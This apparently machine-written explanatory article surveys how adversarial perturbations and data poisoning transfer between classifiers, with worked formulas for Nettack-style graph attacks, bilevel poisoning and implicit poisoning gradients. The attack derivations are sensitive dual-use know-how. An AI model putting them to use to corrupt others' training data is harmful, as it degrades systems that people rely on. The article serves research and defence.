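# How adversarial perturbations transfer between models trained on the same poisoned data

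## What does it mean for a perturbation to transfer when the victim trains on it?

An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to data that causes a machine-learning model to make mistakes. Someone might alter a photograph so that a trained classifier mislabels it, or alter the data a model will be trained on, which is a form of data poisoning. An attacker who poisons data often doesn't know which model will be trained on it, so they usually choose the changes using their own model. If the changes also harm the model later trained on the data, the perturbation has transferred.

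Citation networks are a common test case. Each node is a paper, each link (or edge) is a citation, and each paper's features record which words appear in its abstract. A classifier is given the topics of a few papers and must predict the rest. An attacker who wants one paper misclassified can add false citations around it and leave the altered network for an unknown party to train on. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, carried out this attack on Cora-ML, a network of 2,810 papers. They trained a simple model on the clean network and used it to choose the changes to links and words that would most favour a wrong topic for the target paper. Then they trained other classifiers from scratch on the altered network.

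A graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used model for such data, classified 90% of the chosen papers correctly when trained on the clean network, but only 1% when trained on the altered one. Accuracy on those papers fell from 84% to 17% for a Column Network, a different design that also passes information along links, and from 82% to 2% for DeepWalk, which describes each node using random walks along the links and ignores the words. With false links to randomly picked papers on other topics, the GCN still classified 61% correctly, so much of the drop came from the choice of changes.

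The size of these drops depends partly on the set-up. The attacker could make two more changes than the targeted paper had links, which is enough to outnumber its real neighbours. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) reran seven attacks under stricter conditions. They tuned each attacked model as a practitioner would and included well-connected nodes among the targets. With a single changed link, the 2018 attack (Nettack) caused a GCN trained on the altered Cora network to misclassify 33.5% of the targets. Nodes with many links were misclassified less often, with average error rates between 5% and 28%. The attack does transfer, but the size of the effect depends heavily on how many changes the attacker may make and which nodes are targeted.

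### Surrogate, victim and budget

The surrogate is the model that the attacker trains and uses to choose the changes. The victim is the model that the attacker wants to fail. Some papers call the victim the "target model", which is easy to confuse with the target node, the single node whose prediction the attacker wants to change.

The budget, Δ, is the largest number or size of changes the attacker may make. On a graph with yes-or-no features, each added link, removed link or flipped feature usually counts as one change. The changed graph is called the perturbed graph, or the poisoned graph once a model trains on it.

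Evasion and poisoning differ in when the attacker acts. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) place poisoning in the training stage, where the attacker controls part of the training data. Evasion comes after deployment, when the attacker alters the inputs to a model whose weights no longer change. *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) applies this distinction to graphs by measuring evasion on a network trained before the attack and poisoning on a network retrained after it.

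### Three results that share one name

Researchers use "transfer" for three different findings, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

In **evasion transfer**, an input changed to cause errors in one model, the surrogate, also causes errors in a second model, the victim, whose weights are fixed. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) measures this as the victim's loss on the changed input, $\ell(y, x+\hat\delta, w)$, where $x$ is the original input, $y$ its correct label, $\hat\delta$ the change optimised on the surrogate, and $w$ the victim's weights.

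**Survival after retraining.** The attacker finds the change as in evasion, treating the surrogate's weights as fixed, but the victim then trains on the changed data and could in principle adapt to it. In their benchmark, Ngo and colleagues perturbed the graph for each target node and tested the victim both before and after retraining it on the perturbed graph with the same settings. On Cora, one link chosen by Nettack produced errors on 29.6% of targets before retraining and 33.5% after it. Averaged over three datasets and four architectures, the figures were 27.8% and 32.5%, so retraining on the perturbed graph did not protect the victim. The 2018 experiment is another example, because the surrogate's weights were learned from the clean network and stayed fixed while Nettack selected its changes.

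A poisoning attack transfers when data chosen to make a surrogate perform badly after training also harm a different model trained on them. In *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) chose the changes to the data using meta-gradients, derivatives taken back through the surrogate's training run. Changing 5% of the links in Cora-ML raised the error of a GCN from 16.6% to 24.5%, a Column Network from 17.3% to 20.3%, and DeepWalk from 20.3% to 28.1%. A recent variant works through unlearning, a procedure that removes the influence of chosen data from a trained model. In *Attack by Unlearning* (2026), a corruption optimised on a two-layer GCN also harmed two other architectures after unlearning, and brought one of them close to random guessing on Cora.

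A perturbation that exploits the exact weights of a trained model may become less effective once those weights change. A poison that works by disrupting training may have little effect on a model trained before the attack. Researchers therefore have to report when each model was trained and on which version of the data.

### How a graph network classifies a node

All of these graph experiments concern node classification, in which a model is given one graph and the labels of some of its nodes and predicts the labels of the rest. Labels are usually scarce. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5% of the 2,708 papers in Cora and 0.3% of the 19,717 in Pubmed, a larger citation network.

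A graph neural network (GNN) makes up for the missing labels by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. In the GCN that Kipf and Welling introduced, one layer computes

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where:

- $H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node after $l$ layers. The table at the start, $H^{(0)}$, holds the original features $X$.
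- $\tilde A = A + I$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere, and the identity matrix $I$ links every node to itself.
- $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_i$ counts the links of node $i$, including the link to itself.
- $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that the layer learns.
- $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

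For a single node $i$, this means multiplying the row of each neighbour $j$ by $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$, adding up the results, multiplying the sum by the weights, and applying $\sigma$. With the usual two layers, a node's prediction depends on everything up to two links away.

A paper with two citations has $\tilde d_i = 3$, so its own words enter the sum with weight 1/3. If a false link connects it to a paper that previously had one link, the first paper's own weight drops to 1/4. The false neighbour enters with weight $1/\sqrt{4 \times 3}$, or about 0.29, so it counts for more in that layer than the paper's own text.

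Averaging over neighbours helps when linked nodes tend to share a class (homophily). Papers mostly cite papers on their own topic, so a neighbour's words are usually good evidence of a paper's topic. An attacker can exploit this by linking a node to nodes of other classes. On Cora-ML, 71.4% of the changes made by Zügner and Günnemann's method were new links between nodes of different classes.

An attacker can affect the target node without changing it. Zügner and colleagues distinguish a direct attack, which changes the target's own links or features, from an influencer attack, which changes only other nodes and relies on the averaging to carry the effect to the target. Influencer attacks are weaker. When the attacker controlled five neighbours, the GCN still classified 67% of targets correctly, compared with 1% under direct attack.

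### When the test nodes are already in the training data

Ordinary image classification does not use test images in training. Graph benchmarks such as Cora mostly use the transductive setting, in which the model trains and predicts on the same graph, so the features and links of the test nodes are available during training but their labels are hidden. In the inductive setting, the model classifies nodes or graphs that were absent during training.

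A transductive attack on a test node is therefore also an attack on the training data. The false link is in $\tilde A$, which the GCN uses at every training step. If a labelled paper lies within two links of either end of the false link, a two-layer GCN computes a different output for it, which changes the training loss and the weights learned from it. Zügner and colleagues concluded that the evasion setting, which assumes fixed weights, is unrealistic here because whoever uses the model has to train it on the manipulated graph.

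Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, found that a defender can be perfectly robust to transductive evasion without losing accuracy. If the model trained on a clean graph and the attacker's changes are the only ones that ever occur, the defender can store a copy of the clean graph and use it at prediction time instead of the graph the system receives. This defense fails in the inductive setting, where new nodes arrive. It also fails against poisoning, because a defender who receives the graph after the attack has no clean copy to store.

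In transductive poisoning, the model trains on the perturbed graph and also uses it to make predictions. An error rate measured after retraining therefore combines the perturbation's effect on the learned weights with its effect on the model's input at prediction time.

### Poisoning as one optimisation inside another

The attacker's problem has an awkward structure. The attacker picks a graph, a model trains on it, and only then does it become clear how good the choice was. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because the value of one optimisation depends on the outcome of another. Zügner and Günnemann write it as

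$$\min_{\hat G \in \Phi(G)} \mathcal L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(\hat G)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathcal L_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\hat G)\big)$$

Here $G$ is the clean graph, $\hat G$ is the perturbed one, and $\Phi(G)$ is the set of graphs the attacker may produce within the budget and any other limits. The right-hand part is ordinary training, which finds the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the training loss of the model $f$ on the perturbed graph. In the left-hand part, the attacker searches for the graph whose trained model has the lowest attack loss $\mathcal L_{\text{atk}}$, which falls as the model gets worse. If $G$ replaces $\hat G$ in the right-hand part only, the model learns its weights from clean data and the attack is evasion.

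The attacker wants errors on the unlabelled nodes but does not have their labels. Zügner and Günnemann tried two ways around this. In one, they increased the model's error on the labelled nodes, reasoning that a model with high training error will rarely do well elsewhere. In the other, they used the surrogate to predict the missing labels and treated the predictions as true.

Demontis and colleagues use the same two-level form for independent examples such as images, but in the outer part they score the poisoned model on untouched validation data. On a transductive graph, the outer part uses $\hat G$ itself.

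The attacker cannot find an exact solution in practice. Links are either present or absent, so the attacker cannot adjust them gradually. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes, each a possible change, which gives nearly 8 trillion possible pairs of changes, and a budget of 5% of its links allows 399 changes. Practical attacks add changes one at a time and evaluate them on the surrogate. The victim has its own $f$ and training procedure, and the formula does not guarantee that a graph that is bad for the surrogate will also be bad for the victim, so transfer has to be established by experiment.

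### What the attacker wants and knows

A targeted attack aims at one node, while a global attack aims at overall accuracy. The corresponding terms in the taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues are targeted poisoning and availability poisoning. The usual measure for a targeted attack is the classification margin, which is the model's score for the true class minus its highest score for any other class. The margin is negative when the prediction is wrong.

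Results for availability attacks, which aim to spoil predictions in general, are not comparable with results for attacks that aim to spoil only a few. Demontis and colleagues regard availability attacks as much harder to transfer because their aim is more ambitious. Global budgets, which limit the total number of changes to a graph, can also look smaller than they are. Gosch and colleagues point out that studies have commonly set this total at 100 or more times the average number of links per node. Unless there is also a limit per node, an attacker can use such a budget to rewire many neighbourhoods completely.

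Attackers also differ in what they know about the data, the labels, and the victim's architecture and weights. The common names for these attackers refer to the following combinations of knowledge, though usage varies.

| Attacker | Data | Training labels | Architecture | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Known | Known | Known | Known |
| Gray-box, as in Ngo and colleagues | Known | Known | Unknown | Unknown |
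| Black-box, as in Demontis and colleagues | Type of features only | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

A white-box attacker knows about any defence in use, and so can mount an adaptive attack, which is one designed against that defence. "Black-box" is the least settled of the three terms. Vassilev and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to submit inputs to the victim and observe its predictions. Demontis and colleagues don't allow this, and their attacker instead gathers similar data and trains a surrogate on it.

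Transfer experiments on graphs mostly assume a gray-box attacker. Zügner and Günnemann, for example, gave their attacker the whole graph and the training labels, but not the victim's architecture or weights. Success in this setting shows that a poison can transfer between models trained on the same data, but not that an outsider without the data could make one. The 2018 study did test attackers with partial knowledge of the Cora graph. A direct attack was damaging even when the surrogate had only the tenth of the graph nearest the target, while an influencer attack needed about three quarters of the graph.

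## Why do separately trained models share the same weaknesses?

Two classifiers trained for the same task from different random starting points end up with different weights, yet they often fail on the same altered inputs. Evasion transfer is the simplest case to explain because neither model retrains on the altered data. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, where the attacker shifts many pixels slightly instead of changing whole links.

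Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that an image altered to fool one neural network often fooled others too, even those with a different architecture or trained on a different subset of the data. This transfer is hard to reconcile with an early explanation of adversarial examples, which was that deep networks are extremely non-linear and overfit their training data, so their predictions become erratic away from it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that erratic models would have no reason to misclassify the same inputs, let alone agree on the same wrong class, as separately trained models often do.

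### Many small changes in one direction

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. A linear model computes a score $w^\top x$ by multiplying each input value by a weight and adding up the results. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the input changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. If the attacker may change each value by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. With $n$ input values and weights of average magnitude $m$, this raises the score by $\epsilon m n$.

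The limit on how much each pixel can change stays the same however large the image is, but the total effect of the changes grows with the number of pixels. In MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, each image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by 0.1 can move a linear model's score by about 78 times the average magnitude of its weights.

A deep network has no single weight vector, so the attacker uses the gradient of its loss $J$ with respect to the input:

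$$\delta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the network's weights and $y$ is the correct label. This one-step attack is called the fast gradient sign method. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, it raised a linear classifier's error rate to 99.9% and a deep network's to 89.4%.

On this account, the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches. A large enough perturbation will usually harm any model whose loss gradient has a positive dot product with it. Models that learn the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that harms one tends to harm the others. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks with different random seeds and combined their predictions in an ensemble. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of the examples designed against all twelve networks and 87.9% of those designed against just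 one.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether a linear classifier makes the same mistakes as a deep network. They built adversarial examples on a deep network and gave them to a linear classifier and a radial basis function network, which responds to how close an input is to stored points. When both it and the deep network misclassified an example, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the radial basis function network. The difference supports the idea that adversarial examples transfer because models behave linearly. But 54.3% is also far above the 11% expected from a random choice among the nine wrong digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour explains a large share of transfer but not all of it.

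### How many harmful directions two models share

If each image had only one harmful direction, two models would rarely share it exactly. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) therefore counted these directions. They looked for directions at right angles to one another that each raised the surrogate's loss enough to cause an error.

Many mutually perpendicular directions can each partly align with a model's loss gradient. Suppose $g$ is the loss gradient in a space of $d$ dimensions, and each direction $r_i$, of length 1, must satisfy $g^\top r_i \geq \alpha \lVert g \rVert$, so that its cosine to the gradient is at least $\alpha$. The largest possible number of perpendicular directions is then $1/\alpha^2$, rounded down, or $d$ if that is smaller. For example, 44 perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of 0.15 to the gradient,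 which makes them nearly perpendicular to it, if $d$ is at least 44.

For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 directions per image that fooled the surrogate, 25 of which also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the surrogate in 99% of cases and the victim in 89%. For two convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns, an average of 15 directions fooled the surrogate and only about two of them transferred, although random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

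The models' decision boundaries, where a prediction changes from one class to another, were also close together. A neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from an MNIST image in an adversarial direction, and a second network's boundary was only 0.32 units from the first. The attack allowed a perturbation of 5 units, so it usually crossed both. For most pairs of models, including pairs of different types such as logistic regression and a neural network, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either.

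Part of the reason is the data. Tramèr and colleagues took the average image of a 3 and the average image of a 7, and shifted each digit towards the average of the other class. This attack uses no surrogate model, but it lowered the accuracy of every model they tried, from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional one. They also found that any linear or quadratic model that did not use the difference between the averages classified the digits poorly. An accurate model of those types therefore has to use it, and an attacker can exploit that without seeing the model.

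In one experiment, transfer failed after two central pixels were given opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel alone reveals the digit, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit perfectly. Before this change, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two types of model. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. Two models can therefore be accurate and fragile on the same data without sharing a weakness, if they rely on different patterns.

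### Fragile features that help with prediction

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, turned this dependence on patterns into a general explanation. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] > 0$$

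It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation $\delta$ that the attacker is allowed:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps a model classify correctly, but a small perturbation can reverse it. An example is a faint texture that people don't notice but that reliably distinguishes cats from dogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones. Models trained separately on similar data are therefore likely to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a perturbation that reverses those features can mislead all of the models.

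Ilyas and colleagues tested whether adversarial perturbations really contain useful features, in four steps:

1. They trained a network, a ResNet-50, on ordinary labelled images.
2. For each training image they picked a class $t$, and changed the image slightly until the network predicted $t$.
3. They replaced the image's label with $t$. To a person, the new dataset looks mislabelled: a picture that is plainly a dog might have the label "cat".
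4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on this dataset alone and tested it on unaltered images with correct labels.

The new classifier did much better on real images than chance, which is about 10% on both datasets below. It should have learned nothing useful about those images if the perturbations only exploited quirks of the first network. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet groups part of a larger photograph collection into nine.

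| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, with $t$ chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, with $t$ always the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test because every image from one class receives the label of the next, which consistently pairs the visible content with a wrong label. A classifier that learned from that content would predict the next class on new images. On CIFAR-10, the new classifier predicted the next class only 16.2% of the time and the correct class 43.7% of the time.

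The result depended on which network supplied the perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples to learn to resist them. This network relies less on non-robust features, so perturbing an image against it should add fewer of those features. This time the new classifier was correct on 5.8% of test images and predicted the next class on 65.5%.

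Among five architectures trained on the "next class" dataset, those that reached higher accuracy on real images were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. The sample is small, but we would expect this pattern if transfer depends on how readily a model learns the surrogate's fragile features.

Changing only the data could also make a model less fragile. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 training images so that they kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on these images gave 85.4% accuracy on clean test images and 48.2% under small adversarial perturbations, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% when training on the original images.

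According to this account, the shared directions that Tramèr and colleagues measured are those in which fragile but useful features change. It also covers cases that the linear account explains poorly. Ilyas and colleagues note that some adversarial examples work where a network is not approximately linear, and that making classifiers less linear has not made them more robust.

### Objections to the relabelling experiment

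In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of several replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) argued that the perturbations might also carry faint traces of robust features. When the new labels are random, the visible content no longer predicts them, so even a faint trace can help a classifier. Goh attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of an 88% accuracy to this effect.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted in *Discussion and Author Responses* that such leakage can occur with random labels, but explained that they had designed the "next class" dataset partly to rule it out. Robust features in that dataset point strongly to the wrong class, and a small perturbation can't reverse this. The 43.7% accuracy from the "next class" dataset is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the 63.3% from random labels.

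*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples come from flaws in one classifier rather than from any pattern in the data. These examples did not transfer to other models, and a new classifier trained on them did not learn to recognise real images. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, because the perturbations that contained no useful features were also the ones that did not transfer.

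Eric Wallace suggested instead that the new classifier may be copying the first network, which determined how the images were perturbed and labelled. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the experiment also worked across architectures, so the new classifier could not have been recovering the old one's weights. They added that if it was copying the first network's features, this was what they had hypothesised.

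The experiment shows that one model can learn another's fragile features from data made with that other model, and that those features help classify real images. It does not directly show that two models trained independently on the original data use the same fragile features. The comparison of five architectures comes closest to showing this, since it measured transfer to classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

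### Equally accurate models can have different weaknesses

Many models can often fit the same dataset almost equally well, and statisticians call this group the Rashomon set. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) works out how an attack on the best model affects the others.

For linear models the answer is exact. Let $\hat w$ be the weights of the best model. The attacker moves each input a distance $\epsilon$ in the direction that most reduces that model's score for the correct class, so the new input is $x' = x - \epsilon\, y\, \hat w / \lVert \hat w \rVert$. For a second model with weights $w$, the score in favour of the correct class becomes

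$$y\, w^\top x' = y\, w^\top x - \epsilon \lVert w \rVert \cos(w, \hat w)$$

The damage depends on the angle between the two models' weight vectors. If they point the same way, the second model's score falls by the full $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert$. At 60 degrees it falls by half as much, and at 90 degrees the attack has no effect, even if both models are equally accurate on clean data. With an exponential loss and weight vectors of length 1, the attack multiplies the second model's loss by $e^{\epsilon\cos(w,\hat w)}$. For $\epsilon = 1$, that is a factor of 2.7 when the vectors are aligned and 1.6 at 60 degrees. For deep networks, researchers compare the two models' loss gradients in a similar way.

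Whether an attack transfers depends more on the angle between the two models' decision boundaries than on whether the models differ. Two linear models with parallel boundaries may give different predictions on many inputs, but their weights point in the same direction, so the same attack harms both.

A looser rule holds for any type of classifier. The difference between two models' error rates on the attacked data can't exceed the share of those inputs on which their predictions differ. If the models almost always agree on those inputs, an attack that causes a high error rate in one must also cause a high error rate in the other. Frequent disagreement allows the second model's error rate to be much lower but doesn't guarantee it.

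Hsu and colleagues tested this with small decision trees trained on tabular data, including COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending. They listed all the perturbations that made the best tree wrong and tried them on other trees that were nearly as accurate. Trees whose predictions on clean data differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate on the attacked data. An organisation that detected an attack could therefore switch to a different tree without retraining. The trend supports the rule only indirectly, because the rule concerns disagreement on attacked inputs, not clean ones.

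### What a shared dataset explains

Training data determine which predictive patterns a model can learn, and models that learn the same patterns can fail together, even if their training examples and labels differ. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021), the surrogate and victim models learned from separate sets of classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attacker altered images to push them towards one of the surrogate's classes, then checked whether the victims would assign them to a related class of their own.

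Pushing an image towards "train" with the stronger of two attacks made the victim models predict "large vehicle" in 44.8% of cases, averaged over six architectures. Pushing towards "beetle" produced "spider" in 27.8% of cases, but pushing towards "boat" produced "large vehicle" in 6.3%, so the effect depended heavily on the pair of classes. With the weaker attack, all three averages were at most 8.1%. These results fit the idea that related classes share visual features, and that an attack can transfer through those features even when the models have no label in common.

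### What architecture adds

Architecture affects which of the available patterns a model learns. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate to alter 1,000 images, changing each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 levels. They then tested these images on three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. The table shows the percentage of the images that each model misclassified.

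| Model | One-step attack | Iterative attack | GRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 84.6% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 83.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 81.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 11.9% | 7.5% | 46.3% |
| PiT (transformer) | 14.1% | 11.7% | 61.9% |
| Visformer (transformer) | 18.7% | 14.4% | 72.9% |
| Swin (transformer) | 19.4% | 15.7% | 70.9% |

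The one-step attack is the fast gradient sign method, and the iterative attack repeats it in small steps. The iterative attack was almost certain to fool the surrogate, but it was less likely than the one-step attack to fool each of the other models. This suggests that the extra steps partly fit the perturbation to the surrogate's weights.

Transformers were harder to fool than the other convolutional networks under all three attacks. With the iterative attack, the average error rate was 29% for the convolutional victims and 12% for the transformers. GRA, a more elaborate attack that also uses the surrogate's gradients, raised these averages to 83% and 63%. A different architecture therefore gives some protection, but the models shared more weaknesses than the simpler attacks revealed.

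### What the training method adds

Adversarial training makes a model harder to attack directly, but it can also make the model a better surrogate for attacking other models. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) prepared two versions of each of 36 image architectures, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training. They tested transfer from eight surrogates to sixteen larger victims, with half of each group adversarially trained, using 2,000 ImageNet images and changing each pixel by at most 16 levels.

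Adversarially trained victims classified 48.1% of the altered images correctly when the surrogate had ordinary training, but only 13.2% when the surrogate was also adversarially trained. Victims with ordinary training classified 32.9% and 26.6% correctly, respectively. Attacks from adversarially trained surrogates also transferred better between convolutional networks and transformers. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarial training leads different models to learn similar robust features, which become a shared weakness.

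Each of these comparisons uses the same victims, so differences in the victims' ordinary accuracy can't explain the results. The 13.2% and 26.6% are weaker evidence that adversarially trained victims are more vulnerable than ordinary ones to attacks from an adversarially trained surrogate, because the two figures come from different victims and include images that a victim would have misclassified without any attack.

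In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that a change of 16 levels per pixel can damage an image enough to confuse many models, whether or not they share a weakness. Their main test allows a change of only 4 levels and uses only images that every system being compared classifies correctly before the attack.

Under these stricter conditions, adversarial perturbations still transferred among adversarially trained classifiers. Maps of each system's sensitivity to adversarial changes were also aligned among defences of the same kind. In some comparisons, a shared training goal mattered more than a shared architecture. Perturbations could transfer poorly between two models with the same architecture when only one had been made robust, and better between robust models with different architectures.

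Transfer was especially strong among purifiers, which try to remove a perturbation before the image reaches a classifier. Attacks designed against one purifier succeeded 80.4% of the time on average against others, including filters, image compression and methods based on generative models. All these systems used the same classifier after the purifier, so the figure does not apply to systems that differ in both parts. However, attacks designed against weak purifiers transferred poorly to stronger ones, so the shared classifier was not enough to cause the transfer.

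## Which measurable properties decide how well an attack carries over?

Shared features explain why attacks transfer, but this isn't enough for an attacker to choose a surrogate or for a defender to identify the models most at risk. At USENIX Security 2019, Demontis and colleagues proposed three measurable quantities of the surrogate and target models. They based these quantities on one approximation that covers both evasion and poisoning, and tested them on handwritten digits, Android malware and photographs of faces.

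### How far the victim's loss rises

For evasion, let $\hat g$ be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the input, and $g$ the gradient of the victim's loss at the same input. The attacker may move the input by a straight-line distance of at most $\epsilon$. The argument has four steps:

1. A small change $\delta$ raises the surrogate's loss by about $\delta^\top \hat g$. This treats the loss as a flat slope and ignores its curvature.
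2. Among all changes of length $\epsilon$, the one that points along $\hat g$ makes this product largest. The attacker therefore chooses $\hat\delta = \epsilon\, \hat g / \lVert \hat g \rVert$.
3. The victim's loss depends on its own gradient, so the same change raises it by

$$\Delta \ell \approx \hat\delta^\top g = \epsilon\, \frac{\hat g^\top g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert}$$

4. The inner product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, so $\Delta\ell \leq \epsilon \lVert g \rVert$. The attack reaches this limit when the two gradients point the same way, as they do when the attacker has the victim model itself.

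Dividing the rise in step 3 by the limit in step 4 gives the cosine of the angle between the gradients. So, to a first approximation, the damage is the budget times the size of the victim's gradient times this cosine.

Suppose $\epsilon = 0.5$ and the surrogate's gradient is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. The attacker changes the input by $(0.3, 0.4)$. The table shows the effect on three possible victim models.

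| Victim's gradient | Cosine with the surrogate's gradient | Rise in the victim's loss | Largest possible rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0.4, 0.3) | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The victim with gradient $(4, -3)$ is as sensitive as the one with gradient $(4, 3)$, but the attacker has changed the input in a direction that doesn't affect it. The attack on the victim with gradient $(0.4, 0.3)$ is in almost the best direction, but it has little effect because no change of this size could affect that victim much.

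The type of limit on the perturbation also matters. If the attacker may change each value by up to 0.5, the best change for the surrogate is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which raises the loss of the victim with gradient $(4, -3)$ by 0.5. If the sizes of the changes may instead add up to at most 0.5, the attacker changes only the second value, and that victim's loss falls by 1.5. The cosine is the exact measure only when the limit is on straight-line distance, but similar measures exist for the other two limits.

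### Size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define their three measures as follows, and average each over many starting points:

- The size of the victim's gradient is $S = \lVert g \rVert$. For other types of budget, the way of measuring length changes to match.
- Gradient alignment is the cosine $R = \hat g^\top g \,/\, (\lVert \hat g\rVert \lVert g \rVert)$.
- The variability of the surrogate's loss is $V = \mathbb{E}[\hat\ell^2] - \mathbb{E}[\hat\ell]^2$, the variance of the loss $\hat\ell$ at a given attack point when the surrogate is trained on different samples of data from the same source.

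Variability, which is not part of the four-step argument, matters because a real attack usually takes many steps and climbs to a local peak in the surrogate's loss. If training the surrogate on a fresh sample of data would have moved its peaks, the victim probably does not share the peak the attacker found.

Gradient size and variability depend on the learning algorithm, so they are only useful for comparing models of the same kind. In the digit experiment, for example, a logistic classifier had the largest gradients but was not the easiest model to attack. Alignment is measured between two models, so it can be used to compare quite different surrogates against one victim.

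All three measures are related to a model's complexity, meaning how closely it can fit its training data. Developers often limit complexity with regularisation, which typically penalises large weights during training. Weak regularisation tends to produce larger gradients and a more irregular loss. A simple, strongly regularised model should therefore be harder to attack and make a better surrogate.

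### What replaces the input gradient in poisoning

A poisoning attacker moves a training point $x_c$ and wants to raise the trained model's loss $L$ on clean validation data. The point does not appear in that loss, and affects it only through the weights $w$ that the model learns. The gradient the attacker needs is therefore

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = \frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}^{\!\top} \nabla_w L$$

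The difficult part is $\partial w / \partial x_c$, which describes how the learned weights would shift if the point moved. The attacker can work it out without retraining. Training ends where the gradient of the training objective $\mathcal L$ with respect to the weights is zero. If the point moves slightly, the weights must move too, so that this gradient stays at zero:

$$\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal L + \frac{\partial w}{\partial x_c}^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 \mathcal L = 0$$

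Solving for the derivative and substituting it gives the implicit poisoning gradient:

$$\nabla_{x_c} L = -\,(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_w \mathcal L)\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal L)^{-1}\,\nabla_w L$$

The right factor measures how the validation loss changes with the weights. The middle factor is the inverse of the training objective's curvature, so it is small when the objective rises sharply as the weights move away from their trained values. The left factor measures how moving the point changes the training objective's gradient with respect to the weights.

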